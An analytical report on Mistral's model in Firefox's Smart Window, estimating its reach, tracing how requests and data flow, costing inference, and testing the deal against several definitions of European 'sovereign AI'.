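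The true number of people could be higher or lower than 200 million. According to Mozilla's *Daily and Monthly Active Users (DAU and MAU)*, Mozilla measures each of its products separately and deliberately keeps no identifier that would link them, so someone who uses Firefox on both a laptop and a phone can count twice. Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox* describes how users can switch off the daily message that reports their copy of Firefox as active, and people who do so aren't counted.

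Market share is a different measure. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) compares two widely used trackers:

| Firefox's share worldwide, September 2026 | All devices | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, which counts requests from browsers it classes as human | 3.64% | 7.26% |
| StatCounter, which counts page views on sites that carry its tag | 2.8% | 6.11% |

Chrome has about two-thirds of the traffic on both. Firefox is weakest on phones, where Cloudflare measured its share at 0.66% for the third quarter. In France, its share of mobile browsing was 0.8%, according to Similarweb's *France's Top Mobile Browsers Market Share in December 2024*.

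A person who opens 200 pages a day adds as much to these shares as twenty people who open ten each, so a browser can lose share without losing users. Ad blockers may also stop StatCounter's tag from loading, which would leave some Firefox users uncounted. PiunikaWeb (2026) doubted that this explains much, since people block ads in other browsers too, but it could still understate Firefox's share if Firefox users block ads more often.

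StatCounter's figures also swing too much to track the number of users, so Mozilla's count is the better starting point for estimating reach. PiunikaWeb reported that Firefox's share fell from 5.88% in June 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026. These appear to be desktop figures, since ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* (2025) gave a desktop share of 4.45% for 1 October 2025. If so, Firefox lost more than a third of its desktop share in eleven months and regained all of it in the next four, while Mozilla's count stayed largely stable.

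The most useful figures for individual countries are old. Mozilla's *Public Data Report 2018* gave monthly users of 38.2 million in the United States, 26.5 million in Germany and 13.6 million in France. Mozilla put the worldwide total that year at 256 million, so the United States and France together had about 20% of Firefox's users and Germany had about another 10%. Canada and the UK were not among the seven countries listed, of which Russia had the fewest users, at 9.2 million.

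### The conditions for getting an answer from Mistral

Mozilla's terms and product pages set most of the conditions that a Firefox user has to meet:

1. **Country.** The user must be in the United States, Canada or France. People elsewhere can join a waitlist.
2. **Language.** Mozilla officially supports English and, since September, French.
3. **Device.** Smart Window works only on desktop computers.
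4. **Age.** Users must be at least 18, under Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026).
5. **Account.** They must sign in with a Mozilla account.
6. **Opting in.** They must turn on Smart Window and accept its terms and privacy notice, in addition to the ones they accepted for Firefox and for the account.
7. **Model.** They must choose Mistral and stay with it.

The device rule excludes some of the users Firefox has recently gained in Europe. PC Gamer reported that new EU rules had brought Firefox 6 million more users, but the gain may be entirely on phones and tablets. People who have Firefox only on a phone or tablet can't use Mistral in Smart Window.

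The last condition became easier to meet in July, when Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026) let people see and change the model inside the assistant itself, without opening the settings. Someone who started with Alibaba's model can now switch to Mistral's in a moment, but can leave it just as quickly after a bad answer.

Even someone who meets all seven conditions won't get a Mistral answer to everything they type. According to Mozilla's privacy notice, a small model on the user's computer first classifies what they enter in Smart Window's main box as either a question for the assistant or an ordinary web search. Searches go to the user's search engine, so a person could use Smart Window all day, mostly to look up websites, and rarely send Mistral's model a request.

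### A worked estimate

The table starts with an assumed 100 million people who use Firefox on desktop computers and estimates how many of them use Mistral's model, with one assumption at each step.

| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Use Firefox on a desktop computer | Starting figure | 100,000,000 |
| Live in the United States, Canada or France | 20% | 20,000,000 |
| Turn on Smart Window and use it | 5% | 1,000,000 |
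| Use Mistral's model in it | 50% | 500,000 |

Published figures support only the 20% assumption. It matches the combined 2018 share of the United States and France, and including Canada would raise it slightly. The countries' shares may have changed since then.

The 5% is a guess. It leaves out everyone who is under 18, doesn't want a Mozilla account or has no interest in an AI assistant. It also leaves out people who try Smart Window once and never return, and what happened with Le Chat in France in 2025 suggests there could be many of them.

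Half is an optimistic estimate for one model out of three, and Mistral would probably need Mozilla's recommendation to reach it. If users split evenly, about 333,000 people would use Mistral's model.

The next table varies the two assumptions that matter most for growth. It adds Germany, with 10% of Firefox's users based on the 2018 figures, and the UK, with 3%, which is another guess. It still assumes that half of Smart Window's users choose Mistral.

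| Countries | 5% use Smart Window | 20% use Smart Window |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and France | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The same, with Germany and the UK | 825,000 | 3,300,000 |

Raising use of the assistant from 5% to 20% would quadruple the number of people Mistral reaches, while adding Germany and the UK would increase it by about two-thirds. But Mozilla can open a new country on its own, whereas it can only try to persuade people to use an AI assistant.

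Mozilla's total of 200 million includes people on phones, so doubling these results gives an upper limit for all of Firefox. On these assumptions, Mistral would reach at most a million people in the three current countries, and at most 6.6 million with both the wider launch and the higher rate of use. To reach ten million in the current countries, half of Firefox users there would have to use Smart Window, and half of those would have to use Mistral.

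A million people would be a worthwhile gain for Mistral, whose own assistant probably has a few million users. But they would be a small fraction of Firefox's users, and far fewer than "mass consumer channel" suggests.

Where these people live also matters, because supporters of the deal present it as bringing European AI to Europeans. If people in all three countries take up Smart Window and Mistral at the same rate, only about 130,000 of the 500,000 would be in France and the rest in North America. Mistral is better known in France, so the French share could well be larger. Adding Germany would change the balance most, since it had almost twice as many Firefox users as France in 2018. With Germany and the UK included, Europeans would make up a little over half of the 825,000.

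### The rollout since September

Mozilla does not appear to have added any country between the French launch on 1 September and late November. Linuxiac reported on 24 September that Smart Window was expanding in beta, but a new Mozilla overview of Firefox's three types of window had prompted the report. The list of countries had not changed.

In late October, Firefox 159 introduced a command, /watch, that tells Smart Window to monitor a web page. According to Schäfer's *Mozilla Firefox 159*, a shopper can ask for an alert when a price falls or a product comes back into stock, and Firefox then shows a desktop notification. Mozilla rolled the command out gradually. Mozilla's roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, last updated on 7 October, also includes help with filling in online forms, which the assistant could not do when Mistral joined. All the Smart Window features on the roadmap are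 for desktop computers.

These additions could raise the share of people who keep using Smart Window, especially among shoppers, but they don't make anyone newly eligible.

The next countries will probably be the UK and Germany. Before the French launch, a member of the Firefox team wrote on Mozilla's user forum that the company was planning "UK & Germany later this year" and would continue with other major European markets in 2027. The timetable therefore did not come from Mistral alone.

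Neither launch seems to have happened by early December. *Firefox 161 brings classic theme options, smarter VPN* (Sneddon, 2026) does not include Smart Window in its list of changes in the late-November version. Mozilla's product page still had its waitlist wording around then. Mozilla put the French launch at the top of its September release notes, so it would probably have announced a German or British launch as prominently. There is no sign of a general release either.

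Mozilla could still keep to its timetable. It went from Firefox 155 to Firefox 161 in twelve weeks, and at that pace it would release about two more versions before the end of the year. Even if it meets the timetable, a gradual rollout starting in December would bring Mistral few British or German users in 2026.

### People who don't want AI in their browser

Mozilla gives users a way to refuse all of this. Since Firefox 148, the settings have had a section for AI features. heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* describes three states for each feature:

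- An available feature is visible and ready to use.
- An enabled feature is one that the user has turned on.
- A blocked feature disappears, and Firefox deletes any data that it stored on the computer for a model running there.

Firefox keeps users' choices after updates. A single switch also blocks all of its AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later. People who use the switch don't see Smart Window, according to The Star's *New in Firefox* (2026). heise online reported that the switch is on by default, but that is hard to believe because Mozilla would then be hiding Smart Window from nearly everyone it wants to try it.

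Using the switch to block AI affects Mistral more than not opting in to Smart Window does, because it removes the chance that the user will later notice the Smart Window button and try it.

eWeek reported that workplace administrators can block Smart Window on the desktop version of Firefox and lock the setting so that employees can't change it. They can do the same in the extended support release, a slower-changing version that many organisations prefer. A company worried about confidential pages reaching an outside AI supplier has an obvious reason to block Smart Window, wherever the supplier is based.

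Mozilla has not said how many people block AI features or how many use Smart Window. Its August remark about growing everyday use among testers could be true of a very small group. When the early test began, Mozilla employee laustin wrote in *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a post on the user forum, that the company was "inviting a small number of waitlist users".

Posts on the Mozilla Connect forum give some idea of what people object to. One user, who had chosen Firefox for 20 years, complained that recent changes were making it more confusing. Another disliked that the assistant opened by itself beside each new tab, and a reply acknowledged that testers often raised this. A more favourable user wrote that there was "a lot of negativity around AI", particularly AI built into browsers, but appreciated that Firefox leaves the choice to the user and looked forward to Smart Window reaching more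 countries.

People who post on a browser maker's forum are unusually engaged, so their comments can't show how common either attitude is. The response of Firefox's wider audience is also hard to predict. Mozilla tells advertisers that 60% of the people they will reach through Firefox consider themselves tech-savvy. Such people are more likely than most to try a beta feature and to know where to turn it off.

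## What Mistral gains from each use in data, money and recognition

The fourth premise is that Mistral benefits when people use its model in Firefox. The most likely benefits are conversations it can learn from, payment, and recognition among people who might later buy a Mistral product. Mozilla's privacy rules mostly prevent Mistral from learning from the conversations. The companies have not disclosed any payments, but Mistral's published prices give a good idea of the sums involved.

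### The path of a request

Take the shopper who has six pages about headphones open and asks Smart Window to compare them. Mozilla's privacy notice describes what happens next:

1. A small model on the shopper's computer decides whether the text is a question for the assistant or a web search. If it is a search, Firefox may refine the wording before passing it to the shopper's search engine.
2. If it is a question, Firefox assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. This contains the shopper's words, text from the open pages and any relevant Memories.
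3. Firefox sends the prompt to a Mozilla server.
4. Mozilla forwards it to the supplier of the chosen model. The supplier sees Mozilla's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and not the shopper's.
5. The model writes an answer. If it lacks a fact, Mozilla sends a query to its search partner, Exa, without anything that identifies the shopper.
6. Firefox shows the answer and lists the Memories that went into the prompt. The shopper can turn them off and ask again.

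At the third step, Mozilla also needs to identify each user, because it limits each person's daily use. Its published code for this kind of server checks the user's Mozilla account and keeps a budget for each user, so Mozilla knows which account a request came from but the model's supplier does not.

Questions about earlier browsing involve more of the user's data. If a shopper asks about headphones they looked at last week, Firefox searches the page titles and addresses in the browsing history. It then opens the likely matches in the background and adds their text to the prompt. Deleting a page from the history keeps its text out of the prompt.

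Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* promises that the AI service "cannot directly identify you or your location". The word "directly" matters because Mozilla hides where a prompt came from but not its contents. Someone who asks for a summary of an open email may well send the service their own name. When a question involves a place, the assistant may also work out the user's location to tailor the prompt.

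### Why "private" does not mean "on the device"

| Information | Who processes it | Who keeps it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Mozilla and the model's supplier | Neither keeps them, unless the user gives Mozilla permission |
| Saved chats | Firefox | The user's computer, until the user deletes them |
| Browsing activity used to create Memories | A Mozilla server, by default | Mozilla discards it after processing |
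| Finished Memories | Firefox, which adds relevant ones to prompts | The user's computer, for a "limited period" that later activity can extend |
| Web searches | The user's search engine | The search engine, under its own privacy policy |

Firefox keeps a lot of data on the user's computer, but Mistral Small 4 runs on a server, which has to read the whole prompt to answer it. To create Memories, Firefox sends Mozilla information about the user's browsing, including browsing in ordinary windows, and Mozilla infers the user's interests from it. In Mozilla's example, someone who searches for vegan restaurants and asks whether Oreos are vegan may get a note about veganism.

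"Private" therefore means that Mozilla and its suppliers promise not to keep conversations, and that the suppliers don't learn whose they are. Users have to trust them on this. They would have to take much less on trust if the model ran on their own computers.

The main obstacle to running the model on users' devices is its size. In *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (2025), Ziade, an engineer who worked on the assistant's server software, explained that small, specialised models work well on devices but complex conversation still needs a server. Mistral Small 4 is a 242-gigabyte download, according to Willison's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026). It uses only about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, so it needs relatively little computation for its size, but a computer still needs fast access to all of them. Mistral also publishes a compressed version, which should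 take up roughly 60 gigabytes, judging by its format. That is still too much for most laptops. Mistral also warns that this version does worse on long texts, such as a prompt containing six web pages.

Users who want everything to stay on their own machine can connect a smaller local model to Smart Window themselves.

### Conversations and customer accounts

Besides money, a company with its own AI app usually gets conversations that can improve its next model and a direct relationship with each customer. Mistral gets both from Vibe. It lists model training as "Opt-out" on its own plans, so it can train on users' conversations unless they object. It also has their account details, can see whether they come back and can offer them a paid plan.

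Firefox gives Mistral no training data and no direct relationship with users. "Partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention", Mistral wrote in September, meaning that they do not keep prompts or answers. Mistral therefore can't train on them. It also can't email users or tell whether two requests came from the same person.

This is a loss for a company that says it is tuning its models on regional languages and dialects. Questions from ordinary French speakers, and later perhaps German ones, would show Mistral where its models misunderstand people.

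Mistral may still learn a little. If it runs the servers, it can count requests and measure their length, which it would need to do anyway to bill Mozilla. Mozilla could also pass on its own test results. Users can choose to share chats with Mozilla for human review, but Mozilla has not said whether a model's maker would see them.

Mozilla applies the same data rules, including zero data retention, to every model it offers in Smart Window, so people who choose Google's or Alibaba's model get the same promise as those who choose Mistral's. Mozilla and Mistral have not published their contract, which could contain exceptions, for example to let the supplier investigate abuse.

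### What a request costs

Mistral's *Pricing* lists Mistral Small 4 at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. The table combines these prices with Mozilla's figure of about 2,000 tokens for an average web page to estimate the cost of a question about one page and of the six-page headphone comparison. The answer lengths are guesses, as is the total of 1,000 tokens for Mozilla's instructions, the question and any Memories.

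| | One page | Six pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from web pages | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Other tokens read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of reading, at $0.15 per million | $0.00045 | $0.00195 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 500 |
| Cost of writing, at $0.60 per million | $0.00018 | $0.00030 |
| **Total** | **$0.00063** | **$0.00225** |

A dollar would pay for about 1,600 questions about a single page or 440 comparisons of six pages. Follow-up questions cost extra because the model processes the earlier conversation again, although Mistral discounts repeated text by up to 90%.

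Suppose 500,000 people use Mistral in Smart Window, as in the estimate of its reach, and each asks 1,000 questions a year, or nearly three a day. At list price, the annual bill would be $315,000 if every question covered one page and $1.1 million if every question covered six. Mistral charges 75% more for a business service that lets customers control the region where it processes data. If Mozilla needed that service for Mistral Small 4, the higher figure would rise to about $2 million.

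These sums are small for a company that sells to HSBC and TotalEnergies, and Mistral would have to pay for the computing out of them. Mozilla may also have negotiated a discount. Even with ten times as many users, Mistral would take in at most about $11 million a year at the standard price.

Web searches could cost Mozilla more than running the model. Mistral charges $30 per 1,000 searches on its own platform, and at three cents each, one search costs about 13 times as much as the six-page comparison. Mozilla uses Exa instead, at a price neither company has published. If Exa charges a similar price, Mozilla would save much more by limiting searches than by negotiating a lower price with Mistral.

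### Who may be paying whom

There are four plausible arrangements, which would say quite different things about the deal.

| Arrangement | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Mozilla pays for each use | Mistral has gained another business customer, and earns more as use grows |
| Mistral pays for its place, in cash or with free inference | Mistral is buying access to consumers and expects the exposure to be worth the cost |
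| Neither pays the other | Mozilla runs the public weights itself or pays another company to do so, and Mistral gains only exposure |
| They share revenue | Mistral's income depends on Mozilla finding a way to make money from the assistant |

Mozilla most likely pays someone for each use. It paid the whole cost of its iPhone summaries, and before Mistral joined Smart Window it was already weighing the cost of each model and limiting people's daily use. Mozilla would have less reason to limit use if it got inference free.

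Mozilla could use Mistral Small 4 without paying Mistral, because Mistral released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use without a fee. Mozilla could run the model on rented servers or buy inference from any cloud company that offers it. When Mozilla's engineers compared models for the iPhone feature, they ran all of them, including Mistral Small, on Google's Vertex AI. Mozilla's code for the server that handles requests also has a setting for a Vertex AI account. If Mozilla buys inference from another company, Mistral would earn only what that company has agreed to pay it, which could be nothing.

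This limits what Mistral can charge even if Mozilla buys from it directly, because Mozilla could take the same model elsewhere. Mistral can still offer things the download doesn't include, such as engineering help, a version tuned for Firefox or early access to its next model. Mozilla probably wouldn't benefit from running the servers itself yet, since it would pay for them even when no one was asking questions.

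A payment from Mistral to Mozilla is less likely but would matter more to users, because it would make Mozilla's recommendation of Mistral partly an advertisement.

Revenue sharing looks least likely for now, because Mozilla's most obvious income from Smart Window comes from web searches. The model on the user's computer sends queries either to Google, which pays Mozilla for search traffic, or to the assistant, whose answers Mozilla has to pay for. A more popular assistant could therefore raise Mozilla's inference costs and reduce its search income.

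### Mozilla's dependence on Google

Mozilla reported $658.5 million of Firefox-related income for 2024. Historically, 80% to 90% of its revenue has come from search agreements, mainly with Google, according to heise online's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI*. If that share applies to the 2024 figure, search brought in roughly $530 million to $590 million.

Mistral could not replace that. Even if it paid $10 million a year for its place in Smart Window, that would be less than 2% of Mozilla's search income. Inference is also a minor expense for Mozilla, which planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, around a fifth of it on expanding into trustworthy, open-source AI. The $1.1 million estimate for Mistral Small 4 would be less than 1% of that fifth.

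In his September 2025 penalties ruling in the search monopoly case, Judge Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, partly because a ban could harm partners such as Mozilla. In July 2026 the US Justice Department asked an appeals court to overturn that part of the ruling, as Belfiore reported in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (2026). Google pays its partners a total of more than $26 billion a year. The department argues, among other things, that generative AI is an emerging threat to Google and that a late ban would give the company time to use its monopoly profits to strengthen its position.

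A group of US states has also asked for a ban, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December.

Mozilla warned in August that losing Google's money could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). It told the appeals court that users would lose a privacy-focused browser and that large technology companies would gain more power over the internet, TechCentral.ie reported. Mozilla has an obvious interest in making the danger sound serious. It also has no debt and about $1.4 billion in reserves, enough to cover roughly two years of spending at the 2026 rate, so Firefox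 would not shut down immediately.

Still, Mistral's new way to reach consumers depends on a browser that Google largely pays for. If the court bans the payments, Mozilla may have to cut back on free features such as Smart Window, or charge AI companies for a place in it. Mozilla already plans to reduce its dependence on search over three years, and selling places to AI companies could help. Mistral might then have to bid against Google and OpenAI, which can pay far more.

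### Whether users notice Mistral

Recognition could be worth more to Mistral than Mozilla's payments if it leads Firefox users to subscribe to Vibe. A year of Vibe's Pro plan costs about $180. If one in 80 of the 500,000 hypothetical Firefox users subscribed for a year, Mistral would take in about $1.1 million, which matches the higher estimate of Mozilla's bill. About one in 285 would have to subscribe to match the lower estimate.

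People have to notice which company's model they are using before they subscribe. Mistral has a small advantage on the screens that list the models because its model's name includes the company's name, unlike OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B or Alibaba's Qwen. But people may see these screens only once and, like the It's FOSS tester, pick a model by its label without noticing the maker. They may well then credit Firefox for a good answer.

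Those who do notice will judge Mistral by one of its cheaper models. Mistral recommends Mistral Medium for most tasks and coding, and Mistral Small for "cost-sensitive projects". On its price list, Medium 3.5 costs ten times as much as Small 4 for input and more than twelve times as much for output. Someone disappointed by Smart Window's answers could conclude that Mistral's models are weak without having tried a better one.

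Someone who likes how Smart Window compares headphones and then looks up Mistral may not find what they want, because the company now promotes Vibe mainly for coding and office work. They would also have to open a separate account and leave the browser assistant they liked. Firefox's older chatbot sidebar is a better route to a subscription, because people who choose Mistral there are already using the company's own assistant.

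The most likely customers are therefore probably programmers and office workers who use Firefox, and the browser's tech-savvy audience may include many of them. Mistral could also cite Firefox when pitching to companies, as evidence that a well-known software maker tested and chose its model. That would help its main business even if few people used Mistral in Smart Window.

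## What makes AI sovereign, tested on Smart Window

The fifth premise is that the deal advances European sovereign AI. People use "sovereign" in at least six senses, and whether the premise is true depends on which one they mean.

| Sense | The question behind it | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Legal jurisdiction over data | Which governments can demand my data? | An American cloud company stores French records in Paris |
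| Ownership of the supplier | Who owns and directs the company? | A foreign company buys a French AI developer |
| Control of computing hardware | Who runs the computers, and who makes the chips? | A French company rents Google's servers to run its model |
| Ability to run and alter the model | Can I run it without its maker, and change it? | Only Google can run Gemini |
| Protection from being cut off | Can someone abroad stop me using it? | A supplier closes foreign accounts on its government's orders |
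| Fit with local languages | Does it know my language and country? | A model answers in French but assumes American law |

A product can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a French hospital stores its records in an American cloud company's Paris data center, the data is in France. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data controlled by a company under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored abroad. Moving to a French cloud company would largely solve that problem, but its servers would probably still use American chips.

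### The European Commission's test

The European Commission needed an exact definition of sovereignty when it bought cloud services for the EU's own institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a weight.

| Objective | Weight | Closest of the six senses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Ownership, protection from being cut off |
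| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Jurisdiction |
| Data and AI | 10% | Jurisdiction |
| Operational | 15% | Protection from being cut off |
| Supply chain | 20% | Hardware |
| Technology | 15% | Ability to run and alter, hardware |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Jurisdiction, in part |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | None |

The Commission's criteria do not cover fit with local languages. Language fit hardly matters for the computing services the Commission was buying, but Mistral and Mozilla emphasise this sense of sovereignty most.

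The weights produce a score for comparing bids. Each service also gets a level for every objective, from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full digital sovereignty). According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. A service with full marks on every objective except legal sovereignty, where it got nothing, could therefore score 90% and still be at SEAL-0.

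In June 2026 the Commission proposed a related scheme as part of the Cloud and AI Development Act. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels for public buyers:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The supplier can demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
3. The supplier meets criteria for European ownership, control and staff.
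4. The supplier has full transparency and control over its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

The Parliament and the Council must agree on the proposal before it becomes law (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

Both schemes are for governments, so no one will grade Smart Window under them, but the 2025 framework gives a rough idea of where it stands. An American company controls the service, though EU law applies to it in France. That resembles the description of SEAL-1, and the Commission required at least SEAL-2 in its own tender. Mistral's model would help on the data and AI objective, where SEAL-3 requires AI designed in the EU, but it could not raise the overall level, which depends on the weakest objective.

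Academic writing on sovereignty often starts from dependence rather than a checklist. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. Blancato is concerned about Europe's competitiveness and its strategic dependence, which exposes the EU to supply shocks. On this view, a product makes Europe more sovereign if it reduces what Europeans would lose if a foreign supplier stopped serving them. Adding a French model to an American browser helps only slightly, because Europeans would still lose the assistant if Mozilla withdrew it.

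### Mistral's own definition

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced a funding round, also defines sovereignty as keeping control in four respects: data stays inside the organisation, models are controllable and customisable, computing is private and predictable, and working systems are fully controllable and auditable. None of these requires a European supplier, which suits Mistral because it sells in many countries.

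A bank that runs Mistral Small 4 on its own servers could meet all four conditions. Someone who picks the same model from Smart Window's menu meets almost none of them:

- Their prompts leave their computer.
- They can't customise the built-in models beyond adding Memories, according to Mozilla's help page from May.
- They share computing capacity with other users, under a daily limit.
- They can read Firefox's code but can't inspect the servers that answer their questions.

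The slogan "sovereign AI in everyone's hands" therefore fails Mistral's own test for people who use the menu. Mistral may have meant something looser in September, since it went on to describe technology "rooted in user control, transparency and open innovation". Smart Window comes closer to that description because users can switch models or turn the assistant off.

### Smart Window layer by layer

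The Commission advises buyers to examine the subcontractors and suppliers of the company that signs the contract, as well as the company itself. The table applies this advice to Smart Window.

| Layer | Who controls it | Main law | Can it be replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Mozilla Corporation | US law, plus EU law for users in France | Yes, the code is open and other browsers exist |
| Mozilla's servers | Mozilla; **cloud host not disclosed** | US law, plus local law; **location not disclosed** | Yes, if the user connects their own model |
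| Web lookups | Exa, an American company | US law | By Mozilla |
| Inference for Mistral Small 4 | **Not disclosed** | **Not disclosed** | By Mozilla, or by a user who connects their own model |
| Model weights | Mistral publishes them, and anyone can keep a copy | Apache 2.0 licence | Yes, by another model |
| Chips | The operator of the servers, which depends on the chips' designer and manufacturer | Local law, plus US export rules for American designs | With difficulty |
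| Mistral itself | Its founders and investors; **stakes not given in its funding announcement** | French law | Not by users |

The browser is easier to replace than its American ownership suggests. Mozilla publishes the code under the Mozilla Public License, which allows anyone to modify and distribute it, as the privacy-focused Tor Browser's developers do. A French company could do the same, but it couldn't offer Smart Window as is, because the code requires a Mozilla account to use Mozilla's servers. It would have to supply its own servers or ask users to connect a model themselves.

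Users have little protection if Mozilla withdraws Smart Window. Mozilla's terms of use let the company revoke a user's licence or discontinue the feature "at any time", though it promises to notify users.

Under the arrangement in Mozilla's *Announcing Firefox and Exa Partnership*, someone who chooses a French model may still get an answer based on pages that an American company found.

### Where Mistral Small 4 runs

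The most important gap is the company that runs the model. In its privacy notice, Mozilla identifies neither the host nor the country. The possible arrangements differ a good deal:

- Mistral could run it on its own servers in France. EU law would cover this step, but the prompt would already have passed through Mozilla, which is subject to American law.
- Mistral or Mozilla could use an American cloud company's data centre in Europe. The data would stay in Europe at this step, but American authorities could ask the cloud company for it.
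- The servers could be in North America, where Mozilla launched Smart Window first. A French user's prompt would then cross the Atlantic to reach a French model.

Mozilla used Google's cloud to test an earlier Mistral model, so an American host is a real possibility. Neither company has said whether Mozilla bought Mistral's region-controlled service.

In March, OMG! Ubuntu asked the three models then on offer where they were running. Google's model gave no direct answer, Alibaba's named Alibaba Cloud, and OpenAI's named OpenAI's servers. The reporter was right to doubt these replies, because a model normally cannot check which company owns the computer it runs on and can produce a plausible answer based only on who made it.

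Zero data retention makes location less important. If neither Mozilla nor the host keeps prompts, an authority can't obtain past conversations from either, though it could still try to make a company record future ones. A French company that kept every conversation could therefore put users' privacy at greater risk than an American one that kept none.

### The licence, the chips and the shareholders

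Willison noted at Mistral Small 4's release that it has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people copy, modify, sell and redistribute the model if they meet conditions such as keeping the required notices. Mistral can't withdraw these permissions from people who meet the conditions. It could stop offering downloads or release its next model under stricter terms, but existing copies would remain usable.

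The licence lets, for example, a French university train the model further on Breton texts or a company run it offline, but it doesn't give them Mistral's training data.

Mistral's model almost certainly replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in Smart Window. Both models have the same licence, as does Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, so the September change gave users a European supplier but not a more permissive licence.

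The chips are the hardest part to replace. vLLM is a popular program for running models. Its set-up guide, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, lists eight Nvidia H200 chips as the default configuration, although the guide's sample command splits the model across only two. Nvidia designs these chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. AMD, the best-known alternative to Nvidia, is also American.

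Europe has this problem with almost any large model. In its guidance, the European Commission conceded that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because of the EU's dependence on foreign chips and hardware, and suggested relaxing it temporarily. Failing this test therefore does little to distinguish Smart Window from other AI products. Control of a machine is still different from control of future supplies. A French company that owns its servers can keep using them if exports stop, but it may struggle to replace them.

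Mistral's ownership is mixed as well. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led its Series D funding round, and the Dutch company ASML led the one before. Mistral also lists European investors including BNP Paribas, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Its American investors include Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia, which also makes the chips in that set-up guide.

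The list of investors doesn't show who could block or force a sale, because it leaves out the size of each stake and the voting rights. A small American stake doesn't bring Mistral under American law. But the Commission's framework considers how far a supplier relies on European capital and how well it is protected against a change of control, so the investors would affect Mistral's grade.

### Three ways to use AI in France

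Suppose a French user wants to compare headphones in Firefox and has three options:

- **Menu:** they choose Mistral in Smart Window and leave everything else to Mozilla.
- **French server:** they connect Smart Window to Alibaba's Qwen on a server that they rent from a French company.
- **Home copy:** they run Mistral Small 4 on their own computer and connect Smart Window to it.

| Sense | Menu | French server with Qwen | Home copy |
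|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over data | No, Mozilla is under US law and the host is unknown | Largely yes for prompts | Yes for prompts |
| European ownership | Model only | Server company only | Model only |
| Control of hardware | No | French company runs it, with foreign chips | User runs it, with foreign chips |
| Running and altering the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from being cut off | No | Largely, since the user can move to another server | Yes for the model, no for Smart Window |
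| Local languages | Promised but unproven | Depends on Qwen | Same model, possibly less accurate if compressed |

In most of these senses, the Chinese model on a French server is more sovereign than the French model in Smart Window's menu. Alibaba receives no prompts and can't withdraw the copy. A European cloud company could host the model for people who don't want to manage a server, though those users would give up some control over it.

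Mistral may see no contradiction in this. Its *Models Overview* lists GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside Mistral's own models. It is unclear how Mistral offered GLM to customers, but it evidently did not rule out a Chinese model on principle.

A model's origin can still matter when the model runs in France. Chinese rules require AI services for the public to follow "core socialist values", and a developer may train its models to comply. Users might never notice this when comparing headphones, but it could slant an answer about Taiwan. The owner of a copy can try to train the slant out, but most people would not know how. The six senses of "sovereign" don't cover this problem, but it is a good reason to prefer a European model.

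The home copy gives the user the most control, but most laptops couldn't run it. The examples in Mozilla's instructions for local models are much smaller, with about 3 or 4 billion parameters. One example sets the context size, the amount of text the model can handle at once, to 8,192 tokens. The six-page headphone comparison would need about 13,000, so the user would have to raise the setting or close some tabs. Mistral Small 4 can handle up to 262,144 tokens on a computer with enough memory.

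A user who runs the model at home still depends on Mozilla, which could discontinue Smart Window. The model would remain on their computer, though, and they could use it in another program.

### Regional languages and cultures

Language is the aspect of sovereignty that gives Mistral the best chance of offering ordinary users something distinctive, because they benefit without managing a server or reading a licence. But Mistral did not say in September that its regional tuning had gone into the model in Firefox, which it had released that March.

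Mozilla went a little further, writing that the companies treated multilingual and multicultural tuning as "a core model feature". Rudra went further still, writing that Mistral had tuned the model directly on regional languages and dialects, but he did not report any tests of his own.

Mistral's published scores for Mistral Small 4 don't settle the matter. The model's information page compares it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and several Qwen models on tests of reasoning about long texts, programming and mathematics. With its reasoning mode on, Mistral Small 4 matched or beat gpt-oss-120B on all three. It scored 0.72 on the long-text test with answers of about 1,600 characters, while Qwen models' answers were 3.5 to 4 times as long for similar scores.

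Short, accurate answers based on long texts would be useful in a browser assistant in any language. But none of the three tests measures how well a model writes French, understands a dialect or knows a country's customs. Mozilla has not published its own scores. Mistral's rivals also claim broad language support, and Alibaba advertises the Qwen3 family as supporting 119 languages and dialects.

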